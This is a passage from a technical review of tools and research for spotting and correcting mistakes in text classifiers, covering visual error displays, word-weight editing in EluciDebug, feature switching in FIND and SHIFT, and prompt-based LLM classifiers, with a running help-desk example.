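Another approach is to explain the map in sentences without changing it. *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which gives an LLM summaries of the texts and information about their positions. The LLM then describes clusters, isolated texts and texts that lie between groups. Ten participants, nine of whom had a background in computer science, used a map of online discussion posts to compare CAPE's captions with lists of keywords and with captions the same LLM wrote without the position information. They ranked CAPE's caption most helpful in 64 of 80 comparisons, the caption written without positions in the other 16, and the keyword list in none.

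These are opinions, and nobody tested whether the captions helped people draw correct conclusions. CAPE also treats the map as accurate. One caption said a post was isolated because its subject, car engines, was unusual. That may be right, but the isolation could also be an artefact of t-SNE, and the LLM would still give a plausible reason for it. People who would otherwise have ignored the isolated dot may believe that explanation.

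### Following one mistake through SemLa

SemLa links a map, a table of confused labels and word lists so that users can move between them. Battogtokh and colleagues demonstrate it on BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, using a BERT classifier and 3,080 test questions. Their investigation goes roughly as follows:

1. They sort the table by frequency. The most common mistake is to label requests for a spare card as questions about the charge for topping up by card.
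2. They show both labels on the map, with frequent words printed over the areas where they occur. "Card" lies where the two labels overlap, while "top" and "up" belong only to the second.
3. They lower the minimum frequency for words from 20 to 5. "Extra" and "add" now appear in the overlap and suggest another link between a spare card and an additional charge.
4. They open the misfiled questions and find that SemLa's explanations connect "card" to both labels.
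5. They compare the questions that the classifier labelled as top-up charges with those that really are. "Card" is more common in the first group, and "top" and "up" are less common.

They conclude that the classifier relies too heavily on "card". This is plausible, but the last comparison would look much the same if the classifier had confused questions about cards for some other reason. Replacing "card" in the misfiled questions and reclassifying them would test this more directly. The mistake also occurred only three times, and even the top problem in a sorted table can be too small to be worth fixing.

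A second investigation is better evidence for the tool's value. In a collection with 150 labels, the classifier most often confused questions about vaccines with requests to cancel a reservation. The word display showed no obvious connection. When the researchers switched from words to broader concepts, they saw that many cancellation requests named a country. The misfiled questions all mentioned Cuba, but none of the cancellation requests did, so a plain word list would have missed the link.

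### Who has tried these displays

Most of the people who judged these text systems were experts or the designers themselves:

| System | Intended users | Who judged it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting tool, Winkler and Vogelsang | Engineers who write specifications | Its designers, with informal feedback from industry experts | Match between highlights and the designers' expectations |
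| Rivelo, Tamagnini and colleagues | Subject experts and developers | Its designers | One worked example, no user study |
| DeepNLPVis, Li and colleagues | Model developers | Two language-processing experts | Case studies |
| SemLa, Battogtokh and colleagues | Language-processing experts | Six such experts, one of whom helped to design it | Interviews and ratings |
| iGAiVA, Jin and colleagues | Machine learning developers | Its designers, working with Inetum's developers | Recall after retraining |

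Almost all the experts praised SemLa, but their praise doesn't show that it helped them find more faults or find them faster. The evidence for iGAiVA is firmer, because its designers used it to change a classifier. They located an area of the Ukraine topic with many errors, had an LLM write 525 similar messages, and retrained the classifier. Recall for the topic rose from 18% to 31%, or from eight to 14 of the 45 test tickets. But in another trial, adding 110 messages to the topic about programming errors raised recall for Ukraine even more, to 33%. Jin and colleagues report that choosing examples with the displays worked better than choosing them at random. With so few test tickets, though, the gain in the Ukraine topic is weak evidence that the display led them to the right fault.

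It is also unclear how many experts would use such tools in their daily work. Of the 38 developers who completed Li and colleagues' questionnaire, only about a third used tools made for understanding models. Most watched training figures and logs. An operator has less time for this work than a developer and less training in reading charts of model behaviour.

The system that comes closest to being tested with non-experts, CUVE (Kuppusami, Wang and Nacenta, 2026), classifies spreadsheet data rather than text. Users build a classifier without writing code by designing a small picture whose shapes and colours depend on the values in a row. A card payment, for example, could become a large red circle if it took place far from the cardholder's home and a small green one if it was nearby. The software draws a picture for every row and trains a neural network on the pictures. It then shows a confusion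 table with a checkbox for each count. Ticking a box displays all the pictures behind that count, so the user can look for differences between the mistakes and the correct cases.

Sixteen people tried both CUVE and a programming notebook that already contained the necessary code. Half had built a machine learning model, and the others knew only what machine learning was. These non-experts rated CUVE's usability 16.3 points higher on a standard 100-point scale, yet six of them preferred the notebook. All 16 said the pictures helped them understand the data or find patterns, but nobody checked whether the patterns were real or led to a better classifier. Every participant knew at least basic Python programming, so even the non-experts were not typical help-desk staff.

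The pictures would not work well for messages, because someone would first have to turn each message into columns, such as its length or whether it mentions a price, and most of the meaning would be lost. The checkboxes would be easy to adapt. An operator could tick "17 gift-card messages labelled Payment" and read them beside some that really were about payment.

Nobody has shown whether operators can read a confusion table correctly, notice that a cluster is an artefact, or use a list of words to choose the right repair. It is also unknown whether they would keep opening such displays after the first week. Tests with experts cannot answer these questions, because experts already know what a test set is and which patterns to distrust.

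### A short list of problem topics

For most operators, a short ranked list is probably a better starting point than a dashboard full of charts. Kuksenok and Praß found that the question "which 2-3 topics are the biggest problem?" worked best as a display for jobpal's chatbots. Two of the experts who tried SemLa also wanted it to guide users through common tasks step by step, although they valued the freedom it gave them. For the shop, the list could read:

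1. Gift card: 20 of 20 messages wrong, 17 of them sent to Payment.
2. Refund: 12 of 260 wrong, 7 of them sent to Delivery.
3. Payment: 8 of 180 wrong, 5 of them sent to Refund.

Each line should open the messages, along with the words that distinguish the mistakes from the correct cases. This keeps the useful parts of the larger systems, but the operator sees them only when she has a particular problem to solve.

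Ranking topics by error rate would put a topic with one message and one mistake at the top. Ranking by the number of errors favours large topics, and could push a small but urgent one, such as reports of dangerous products, too far down the list to be noticed. A reasonable compromise is to rank by the number of errors, let the operator give some topics extra weight, and show the counts so that she can decide whether she agrees with the order.

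SemLa's experts valued different features, which is a good reason to keep the full confusion table easy to reach, especially for developers, but not a reason to open with it. The short list's main limitation is that it contains only known errors. It needs messages whose correct topics someone has checked. If those are only the messages the operator happened to correct, the ranking will partly reflect which messages she has looked at. The list will also miss Dora's signature until it causes a mistake. A separate list of the words that decide the most labels, with names and greetings left in, could reveal the signature sooner.

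## Correcting a classifier through labels, words and rules

Once an operator knows that gift-card messages end up under Payment, or that the word "Dora" determines too many labels, she can relabel messages, change how much certain words count, switch off patterns that a neural network has learned, or write rules.

| Correction | What it costs the operator | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel messages or add new ones | Reading time, often for dozens of messages | The classifier may learn the right label for the wrong reason |
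| Add, remove or reweigh words | Deciding which words matter, and how much | Other messages with the same word, and sometimes messages without it |
| Switch off learned features | Judging each feature from examples, usually with a developer's help | Useful patterns that share a feature with a harmful one |
| Write rules | A few minutes per rule, then upkeep | Messages that are exceptions to the rule |

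Relabelling is the easiest correction to understand, but a label gives the right answer without the reason. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer who files an email from her colleague Bob under "sports" because it mentions hockey. She can only hope the program learns from the mention of hockey rather than from the sender. The shop has the same problem with Dora. The paper's prototype, EluciDebug, lets people correct the reason directly.

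### The principles behind EluciDebug

EluciDebug looks like an email program that sorts messages into folders by topic. It explains each prediction, and the user corrects the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues based the design on seven principles:

| Principle | Meaning | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Describe the real classifier, not a simplified one | The size of each word in a word cloud comes from the classifier's own formula |
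| Be complete | Leave out nothing the classifier uses | One panel lists every word it uses, and a bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation short enough to follow | The classifier starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Let people correct the explanation itself | Users add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change their importance |
| Be reversible | Let people take back a harmful change | Users can undo any number of word changes |
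| Always honour feedback | Never appear to ignore a correction | Every label joins the training data, and word changes keep their force as labels accumulate |
| Show small changes | Make the effect of each action visible | Arrows mark rises and falls in confidence, and a grey background marks messages that have just changed folder |

Some of these principles come from studies in which people gave up. For example, owners of learning thermostats stopped correcting them when the corrections seemed to have no effect. In other studies, people ignored explanations unless they saw a benefit in reading them.

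Completeness and brevity conflict because a typical word-weighing classifier uses thousands of words. Kulesza and colleagues resolved this by shrinking the classifier. The software picks the ten words whose presence or absence best separates the topics, and the user can then add more. When she types a new word, the display shows how many messages contain it before she adds it. Early tests had found no gain from raising the number of automatically chosen words from 10 to 50, so the limit seemed harmless.

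### What happens when someone drags a bar

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes. For each topic, the classifier takes the topic's share of the labelled messages and multiplies it by a probability for every word in the new message, counting repeated words each time. The topic with the largest product wins. The probability of a word in a topic is:

Pr(word | topic) = (s + n) / (S + N)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the topic's labelled messages, and N is the sum of n over all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing term s is the number of imaginary uses added for the word, normally one, and S is the sum of s over all the words. Without smoothing, a single word that never occurred in a topic's labelled messages would reduce that topic's product to zero.

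Dragging a word's bar upwards raises s for that word and topic. Suppose the classifier uses ten words and has counted 40 uses of them in each topic. "Goalie" has occurred once in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. The user then raises its smoothing term for hockey from 1 to 9:

| | Hockey | Baseball | "Goalie" favours hockey by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.040 | (1 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 0.020 | 2 to 1 |
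| After | (9 + 1) / (18 + 40) ≈ 0.172 | (1 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 0.020 | 8.6 to 1 |

The change also affects words the user did not adjust. The denominator of the hockey fraction has grown from 50 to 58 for all ten words, so the other nine each lose about 14% of their probability in hockey. A word that used to favour neither topic now favours baseball by 1.16 to 1. If a message contains five of the other words but not "goalie", the odds shift towards baseball by a factor of 1.16⁵, or about 2.1. A message previously rated 60% likely to be about hockey would drop to about 42% and move to the baseball folder. The pairs in the 2011 email study often met side effects like this and could not work out what caused them.

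Under this formula, a correction can lose influence as real uses of the word accumulate. Nine imaginary uses of "goalie" outweigh one real use but would hardly matter beside 200. EluciDebug therefore raises s as the number of real uses grows, so nine imaginary uses for one real use become 90 for ten.

Adding labels is a slow way to remove a bad clue because labels act through the word counts, n. Suppose "Dora" occurs 30 times under Refund and never under Login, the two topics have equal totals, and s is 1. The name then favours Refund by 31 to 1. Adding one of Dora's login messages under the right topic reduces this to about 15.5 to 1, which still strongly favours the wrong topic. Removing "Dora" from the word list ends its influence at once.

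### Correcting words compared with labelling

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people from a university and the surrounding community, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Each had 30 minutes to make the program sort messages about hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. The program started with five labelled messages per topic and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used EluciDebug, while the other 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages.

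| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed and adjusted | 34.5, 8.2 and 18.3 | Not possible |
| F1 with the words in the interface | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words, calculated afterwards | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the limited word lists, EluciDebug's users got better results from about a quarter as many labels. They rated their version more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 on a six-point scale), and their answers to a standard workload questionnaire showed no sign that it was harder to use. On average, they removed more than seven of the ten words the software had chosen.

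The result reversed when the researchers retrained everyone's classifier with all the words in the labelled messages, using only people's labels and ignoring their changes to words. The people who had only labelled messages reached 0.94, and EluciDebug's users reached 0.87. So the ten-word limit, which made the classifier easy to explain, had lowered the labelling group's score by 17 points. The labels from EluciDebug's users also did slightly better on their own than the word lists they had built by hand.

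For the same number of actions, labelling never beat EluciDebug, but the labelling group took only about 10 seconds per label, while EluciDebug's users took about 17 seconds per change of any kind. An operator with half an hour may therefore do better by labelling if the shop has plenty of messages and the classifier can use every word. Three of EluciDebug's users labelled nothing, so the word tools may also have drawn people away from labelling.

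The 52% gain in understanding comes from a test in which the researchers gave everyone three short messages about swimming and tennis as the program's only training data, then asked how it would label 12 new ones and why. EluciDebug's users also received a chart of the important words, which must have helped. Nearly everyone spotted obvious words such as the name of a sport. The groups differed most on words with no natural link to the topic, where EluciDebug's users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. Dora's name is a clue of this kind, so the result is encouraging for maintenance. Few people in either group realised that the number of messages in a folder also affects the prediction, even though EluciDebug had a chart of it. Across all 77 people, better understanding was only weakly correlated with a better classifier (0.28).

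Editing words seems most useful when there are few messages to label, as with a new Gift card topic, or when the operator knows that a particular word is misleading. For an established topic with thousands of messages, labeling more of them is probably better.

### Building a classifier from labels and word lists

*ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) describes a Microsoft system that combines both kinds of correction for people who start without a classifier. The system is designed for rare categories. If one web page in 10,000 is a book review, someone who labels randomly chosen pages has to read about ten million to find a thousand reviews.

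A user of ICE works roughly as follows:

1. She searches for a few pages that belong to the category and a few that don't, and labels them.
2. ICE trains a classifier within seconds and scores the remaining pages.
3. It selects pages that would be useful to label, such as those with scores between 0.70 and 0.75, and fills in its best guess. She corrects the wrong guesses.
4. She adds dictionaries, which are lists of words that express one idea. For recipes, one person made lists of ingredients, utensils and measurements.
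5. She reviews the mistakes and decides what to do next. Mistakes on pages the classifier has trained on often mean that it lacks a useful word list. Mistakes on other pages suggest that it needs more labels.

Selecting useful examples in this way is called active learning. It helps people who don't know how varied a category is, because they only have to recognise an example when they see it. Someone who relied on search alone might forget whole kinds of recipe.

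Members of the ICE team built three classifiers this way. Simard and colleagues compared them with classifiers trained on 330,398 labelled pages from a web directory, with 10,000 words and phrases as features. They measured recall at a precision of 80%.

| Category | Time | Labels | Features | Recall with ICE | Recall with 330,398 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6.9 hours | 767 | 68 | 90% | 93% |
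| Mathematics | 5.4 hours | 588 | 66 | 31% | 50% |
| Video games | 2.6 hours | 406 | 32 | 43% | 82% |

The cooking classifier is impressive for a day's work, but the other two miss most of the pages they should find. One reason is that dictionaries contain only what their author knows. The person who built the video-games classifier didn't know that players form groups called clans, so the classifier missed pages about them. When the researchers kept the labels but replaced the dictionaries with the 10,000 words and phrases, the classifiers improved. This matches the reversal in the EluciDebug experiment, where people's labels also produced better classifiers with all the words than with a list they had chosen.

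The testers were colleagues of the system's designers, and some were machine learning experts, though the experts did not build the best classifiers. A team working on Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, provides better evidence for operators. A subject expert without machine learning training took 135 minutes to build a classifier that recognises compliments such as "Cortana, you are great". Simard and colleagues describe the classifier's precision as high but give no figures.

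A single word can spoil a dictionary. *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (2016), a later paper from Microsoft, explains why. A dictionary's value for a text depends only on N, the number of matches:

value = log(1 + N)

Suppose the shop's operator makes a gift-card list containing "gift card", "voucher" and "card". The message "My card was declined, so I tried another card" has two matches and a value of log 3, or about 1.10. "The voucher code doesn't work" has one match and a value of 0.69. The message about a payment problem therefore gets a higher value than the one about a gift card. Simard and colleagues give a similar example with abbreviations of American states, where "in" and "or" match almost every page. An interface can reduce the risk of such false matches by showing what each word on a list matches, starting with the most frequent word.

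### Writing rules

A rule specifies both a condition and a result, such as "If a message contains 'gift card' or 'voucher', label it Gift card." The operator can write one before the shop has received any examples. If the software applies the rule directly, she knows what it will do. But this rule would mislabel "I ordered a gift card two weeks ago and it hasn't arrived", which belongs under Delivery, so she will have to add an exception, and later that exception will need one too.

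Software can also use rules to produce training data. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes methods that turn a person's written reason into a rule that a text either matches or doesn't. The software applies the rule to unlabelled texts, gives the matches a provisional label, and trains the classifier on them. If the gift-card rule matches 200 old messages and 30 of them are about late deliveries, the classifier learns from 170 correct labels and 30 wrong ones. It can also learn from the other words in those messages, so it may recognise a gift-card problem in a message that contains neither of the rule's terms. The operator should read a sample of the matches before the classifier is trained on them, because one bad rule can mislabel many messages at once.

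Rules can express things that a list of words can't. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni quote a correction to a hate-speech classifier that gives more weight to "dumb" when it comes directly before a hateful word, and to the combination of the two. They note that such detailed corrections require more expertise. With an LLM classifier, an operator can write a rule as an ordinary sentence in the prompt.

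### Switching off what a neural network has learned

People can sometimes correct the features a neural network has learned, even though it has no word list to edit. Just before it chooses a label, a typical network reduces the text to a list of numbers. Each number is a feature that responds to certain patterns and has a weight for every label. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch off features that look irrelevant or harmful.

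For each feature, FIND collects the phrases from the training texts that activate it most and shows them as a word cloud. People choose the label that the cloud suggests, or answer that it could be either. If the majority disagrees with the way the network uses the feature, the software switches it off. In symbols, the network's final step becomes:

label scores = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

The list f contains the features, W contains their weights, and b contains a constant for each label. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Q starts as a grid of ones the same size as W, and the software multiplies the two entry by entry. Changing a feature's column in Q to zeros removes that feature's effect on every label. The software then retrains this last step on the original data so that the weights of the remaining features can adjust to the removal.

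Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested FIND on small networks with 30 features, with ten crowd workers answering each question. One network distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in the 20Newsgroups collection. Many of its features responded to the names of people who posted there, much as the shop's classifier responds to Dora. The researchers disabled about 14 features based on the workers' answers. F1 fell slightly on similar posts, from 0.853 to 0.828, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from outside the collection. An operator who tested only on messages like the old ones would have concluded that the correction had failed.

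Two other tests concerned gender bias. In the first, a network that sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses relied partly on the person's gender. After about 11 features were switched off based on the workers' answers, one measure of how unequally the network's errors fell on men and women dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and another from 0.338 to 0.149. In the second test, following the workers' answers made gender bias worse in a network that detected abusive posts.

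Part of the problem was that some features mixed useful and harmful patterns. Phrases such as "his surgical expertise" indicate both an occupation and a gender. Most workers kept features with such phrases because the occupation was relevant, even though the instructions had told them not to treat gendered words as evidence. The researchers then had one person switch off every feature in which gendered words were prominent. This reduced bias further for the biographies, where F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933. For abusive posts, this meant switching off 18 of the 30 features. Bias fell on most measures, but F1 dropped by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other.

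FIND also becomes laborious with larger networks. The standard version of BERT has 768 features at this stage, so an operator who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than six hours.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applies the same idea to language models with a method called SHIFT. The method finds features with sparse autoencoders, as Dugan and colleagues did for their detectors of AI-written text, and keeps only those that contribute to the classifier's decisions. For a classifier that predicted people's professions from biographies, this left 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant and switched them off, which removed almost all of the classifier's reliance on gender. An operator could feasibly review 67 features, but nobody without training reviewed them in this study.

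*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the procedure on two models, using an LLM to judge whether a person could understand each feature. Switching off the selected features again made a biased classifier more accurate. An LLM might therefore be able to shortlist features for the operator, although an understandable feature isn't necessarily one that should be switched off.

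### Marking the words a neural network should use

Operators may find it easier to mark words than to judge features. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for non-experts that highlights the important words in a text. The user clicks a word to tell the network to rely on it more or less. She can also do this from a ranked list of words, and the correction then applies wherever the word occurs.

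XMD then retrains the network with two goals at once:

total error = error in the labels + distance between the network's word scores and the user's corrections

A word the operator removes has a target score of 0, and a word she adds has a target of 1. If "Dora" scores 0.6, removing it adds a squared error of 0.36, and retraining pushes the score towards 0. But the score comes from an explanation method, which may not be faithful. The network could learn to give "Dora" a low score while still using the name in a way the method doesn't detect, so the operator should also test the network's labels.

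When XMD shows single texts, it includes only those the network has labelled correctly. The highlighted words explain the predicted label, so marking them on a mislabelled text could reinforce the mistake. This restriction is reasonable, but an operator usually starts from a mistake. If Dora's login message is labelled Refund, the operator would have to find a correctly labelled refund message that contains Dora's name, or use the word list.

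The accuracy tests involved no users. Lee and colleagues used words that people had marked for an earlier dataset of film reviews as corrections. With one distance measure, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.0% on similar reviews, from 89.0% to 94.4% on restaurant reviews and from 82.0% to 94.0% on a separate set of film reviews. For hate speech, they trained the network to ignore the names of social groups. Accuracy then rose by up to 3.4 points or fell by up to 5.2 on one unfamiliar dataset, depending on the settings. Hateful posts often name their target, so ignoring such names can remove useful information as well as a bias.

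Two graduate students marked words in 50 texts with XMD, taking about 60 seconds per text, and in 50 others from scratch, taking about 110 seconds. XMD saved them time in marking words, but the test doesn't show that marking words is better than labelling. Hartmann and Sonntag cite an earlier experiment in which giving a label and marking words took twice as long as giving a label alone. They also warn that people who know the right label may explain it poorly, and that invalid explanations could harm the classifier.

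Some methods turn marked words into ordinary training data, which works with any classifier that learns from examples. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe experiments in which crowd workers read explanations of ten predictions and marked the words that shouldn't matter. The software deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. After each of three rounds, the classifier did better on unfamiliar texts. Other methods create extra examples. The shop could copy Dora's refund messages, replace her name with other customers' names and keep the label. Her name would then predict Refund less well, and nobody would have to change the classifier's internal numbers directly.

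### What the research has left out

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey covers 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair language models. It sorts the repairs into three groups: changing the model's parameters directly, improving the training data, and influencing how the model trains. No study had compared the three to find out which works best for a given task or model. Hartmann and Sonntag found the same lack of comparisons a year later.

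Many of the faults were also unrealistically easy. Researchers often chose datasets with obvious accidental clues, some of which a developer could have removed by deleting punctuation and names before training. Dora's signature is arguably one of these. Rarer faults are harder to find because they don't show up in an overview, and an operator might have to read many individual explanations to find one. Removing something a classifier has learned is also easier than teaching it something new. An operator can cross out "Dora", but if the classifier has never learned to treat vouchers as money, there is no highlighted word for her to correct.

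Four of the 15 studies simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. This is a problem because real feedback is selective. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite research in which people corrected only the few words that surprised them most, and lay people were poor at adjusting weights by the right amount. An operator may therefore do better with choices such as "ignore this word" than with a bar she can drag to any height. People also disagree, and the survey found no settled way to combine conflicting corrections. If one colleague crosses out "card" and another adds it, the interface should at least show them the conflict.

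None of the studies measured everything a repair requires, which includes producing the explanations, the person's time, and retraining. All of them used English, and only two used pretrained language models such as BERT. The survey found no wide use of these repair methods outside research, and it recommends testing them with the people who would use them.

### When a correction seems to have worked

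Correcting a classifier may also lower people's opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, an image study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. Partly for this reason, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni considered it safer to collect corrections from developers or subject experts than from end users.

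Newer experiments with text suggest a different conclusion. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The classifier showed the five words that had counted most towards each label. Participants saw three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier was 80% accurate in every round.

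One group gave no corrections and had no reason to expect the classifier to change. A second group corrected the classifier's labels and rated its words, and a third did the same but also chose better words. Both correcting groups were told that the system would learn from their input. After each round they waited 45 seconds for it to update, but it was never actually updated.

Among 144 crowd workers, estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose with each round. Because everyone had seen the passages in the same order, the researchers repeated the experiment with 94 computing students and varied the order. Estimates again rose between the first round and the last, and the students came to find the highlighted words more relevant. Giving more detailed feedback made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment.

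The rise also occurred in the group that gave no corrections, so neither correcting the classifier nor expecting an update can fully explain it. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. This seems plausible, since a word that looks odd at first can look sensible after 30 examples. If so, showing people explanations for long enough could make a classifier seem better even when nobody repairs it.

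In an extended version of the image experiment, with 107 people, participants' estimates of accuracy fell over time although actual accuracy again stayed at 80%. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this experiment, but the results section reports no significant effect on either. People who redrew the boxes around faces did judge the system's change over time more negatively than those who only marked answers right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues think the image and text results differ because people can disagree about which words matter, whereas a box is plainly right or wrong. This explanation remains a guess because the experiments also differed in other ways.

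An operator who says that the classifier has improved since she corrected it may simply have got used to it. A supplier who asked its clients whether the last update had helped might hear "yes" even if the update had never run. The interface should therefore not encourage this impression with a message such as "Thank you, the classifier has learned from your correction." It could instead report what happened:

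- "Saved. The classifier will use this correction after tonight's retraining."
- "Your change moved 14 messages from Payment to Gift card and 3 from Refund to Login. Open them."
- "Your change moved no messages."

The last message may be disappointing, but it tells the operator to try something else. It also satisfies EluciDebug's principle of honouring feedback, which requires the system to use a correction but not to claim that it helped.

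EluciDebug's arrows also need care, because a green arrow with the note "Confidence increased by 9%" looks like good news, but confidence can rise on a wrong label. It would be safer to show changes in confidence in neutral colours and keep green for a rise in the number of correct labels on messages that someone has checked. Before a change takes effect, the interface could also preview the messages it would move, including those that don't contain the edited word. In the hockey example, the user would see that making "goalie" more important would send another hockey message to baseball, and she could lower the bar for that word.

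## Correcting a classifier by rewriting its instructions

If the shop uses an LLM classifier, the operator can correct it in ordinary sentences. Suppose the prompt describes Gift card as "questions about gift cards", and the classifier files "My voucher was declined at the checkout" under Payment. The operator can add "including vouchers that fail at the checkout" to the description of Gift card, and the new wording applies from the next message. But she can't tell how it will affect the classifier's labels without running messages through the classifier. It might also move messages about declined bank cards to Gift card, or it might change nothing.

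### Names, definitions and examples

Besides the written definitions, an LLM's labels depend on the usual meanings of words like "refund", which it learned in training, and on any labelled examples in the prompt.

To separate these influences, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave each label the definition of a different one. In the shop example, the prompt would define Refund as trouble logging in and Login as a request for money. On news reports about protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original labels 56%. In a smaller test, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed them 24.5% of the time and kept to the original labels 57%.

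Operators wouldn't write such a prompt on purpose, but they sometimes give a label a meaning that its name doesn't suggest. If the shop decides that Refund should cover only refunds it has already promised, the model may still go by the name and apply the label to first requests for a refund. Newer models may follow definitions more closely.

How much the definitions matter also depends on the task. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) scored models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Shuffling the definitions lowered GPT-4's score from 0.83 to 0.74 on a familiar logic task, and from 0.42 to 0.27 on sorting hateful and offensive posts. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will follow her next definition closely because it followed the last one.

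Labelled examples in a prompt can almost completely override a label's definition. Some systems search a store of labelled texts for those most similar to the new one and add them to the prompt. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but left the old labels on these examples, Mistral's F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02. After they relabelled the same examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the collection of texts. So an operator who redefines the label Refund also has to relabel its examples, or the classifier may keep using the old meaning. An interface can help by showing each label's name, definition and examples on one screen.

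### Labelling, rules and prompts compared

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, tested whether writing prompts works better for untrained people than labelling texts or writing rules. They recruited 37 people without programming experience, nearly all of them undergraduates, and asked them to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove" as a personal test set, then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in varying order:

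- The labelling tool picked out comments it was unsure about, and trained a classifier on the person's answers.
- The rule tool removed comments that contained chosen words, such as an insult together with the name of a political party. It also suggested similar phrases and caught variant spellings.
- The prompt tool sent each written description to GPT-4 and showed which description had removed a comment.

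The table shows the differences between the average scores after 15 minutes.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | −0.023 | +0.232 | +0.105 |
| Prompts minus labels | +0.074 | +0.205 | +0.141 |
| Rules minus labels | +0.097 | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts had the best F1 because of their higher recall. A person who writes "remove threats of violence" doesn't have to list every way of threatening someone. The only significant difference in precision was between rules and labels. Accuracy was almost the same for all three tools, but it means little here because people wanted to keep about 65 of their 100 comments.

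Prompts were also the quickest to write. On average, people reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, but after that their prompts hardly improved. Rules kept improving, and the prompts' lead over them shrank from 0.155 after five minutes to 0.105 after fifteen. We can't tell from the experiment whether rules would eventually have caught up, which matters because an operator maintains a classifier for months.

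One reason for the plateau is that people mostly added descriptions of new kinds of unwanted comment. They found it harder to make existing descriptions more specific, which would have improved precision. Some also did not know what to change. One person's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", apparently because of an instruction about harmful descriptions. Another person pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through. Several people gave up on general descriptions and instead listed forbidden words or kept pasting in misclassified comments, so they were in effect writing rules and labelling again.

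The tool used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and current models would probably make fewer baffling mistakes. But a better model would not by itself help people work out which insults they consider mild and which serious.

Despite the difference in scores, people did not significantly prefer any of the three tools overall. Which one they found easiest depended on what they already knew about the comments they wanted to remove:

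| What the person knows | Easiest tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises unwanted comments but can't describe them | Labelling | Nobody has to put an intuition into words |
| Can describe a general kind of comment, such as threats | Prompt | The LLM recognises wording that nobody listed |
| Wants to avoid one topic or event | Rules | A short list of words is enough, and its effect is predictable |

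People found labelling the least frustrating, although they read an average of 133 comments with that tool and only 53 with the prompt tool. The difference matters to moderators because reading abuse is a burden. One participant worried that if all the comments happened to mention Texas, the labelling tool might learn to look for the word "Texas". The shop's trained classifier made this kind of mistake with Dora's name.

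A help desk could combine these methods. When the operator can't yet describe a topic, she could label a few messages, and the software could turn them into a prompt. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) describes a simple tool of this kind for teachers who sort exam questions by the type of thinking they require. The teacher supplies sample questions, and the tool extracts their main verbs and puts both into the prompt. Fifty people tried it for ten minutes each and rated it 78.2 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which doesn't measure whether their prompts labelled questions correctly.

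### Small edits for the user to approve

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, developed a method for getting past the plateau. An LLM proposes changes to the prompt, and the user steers it and approves the result. Each prompt has a general description, a list of criteria for inclusion, a list of criteria for exclusion, and up to four examples. For the shop, the Gift card prompt might look like this:

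- **Description:** messages about buying or using a gift card.
- **Include:** vouchers that fail at the checkout.
- **Exclude:** gift cards that the customer ordered by post and is still waiting for.

The method works as follows:

1. The user writes a short description or supplies an example, and an LLM drafts a fuller description for her to edit.
2. The software classifies each text five times and asks the user to label 20 texts, choosing mainly those that received different labels in different runs.
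3. It uses her answers to improve the prompt, for example by adding criteria.
4. Later, as she reads texts that the classifier has labelled, she marks mistakes. The LLM suggests a reason for each mistake, and the software groups mistakes with similar reasons.
5. She picks either a group or one mistake that matters to her. If she picks a single mistake, she also explains what she wanted, usually by editing a reason the LLM has drafted.
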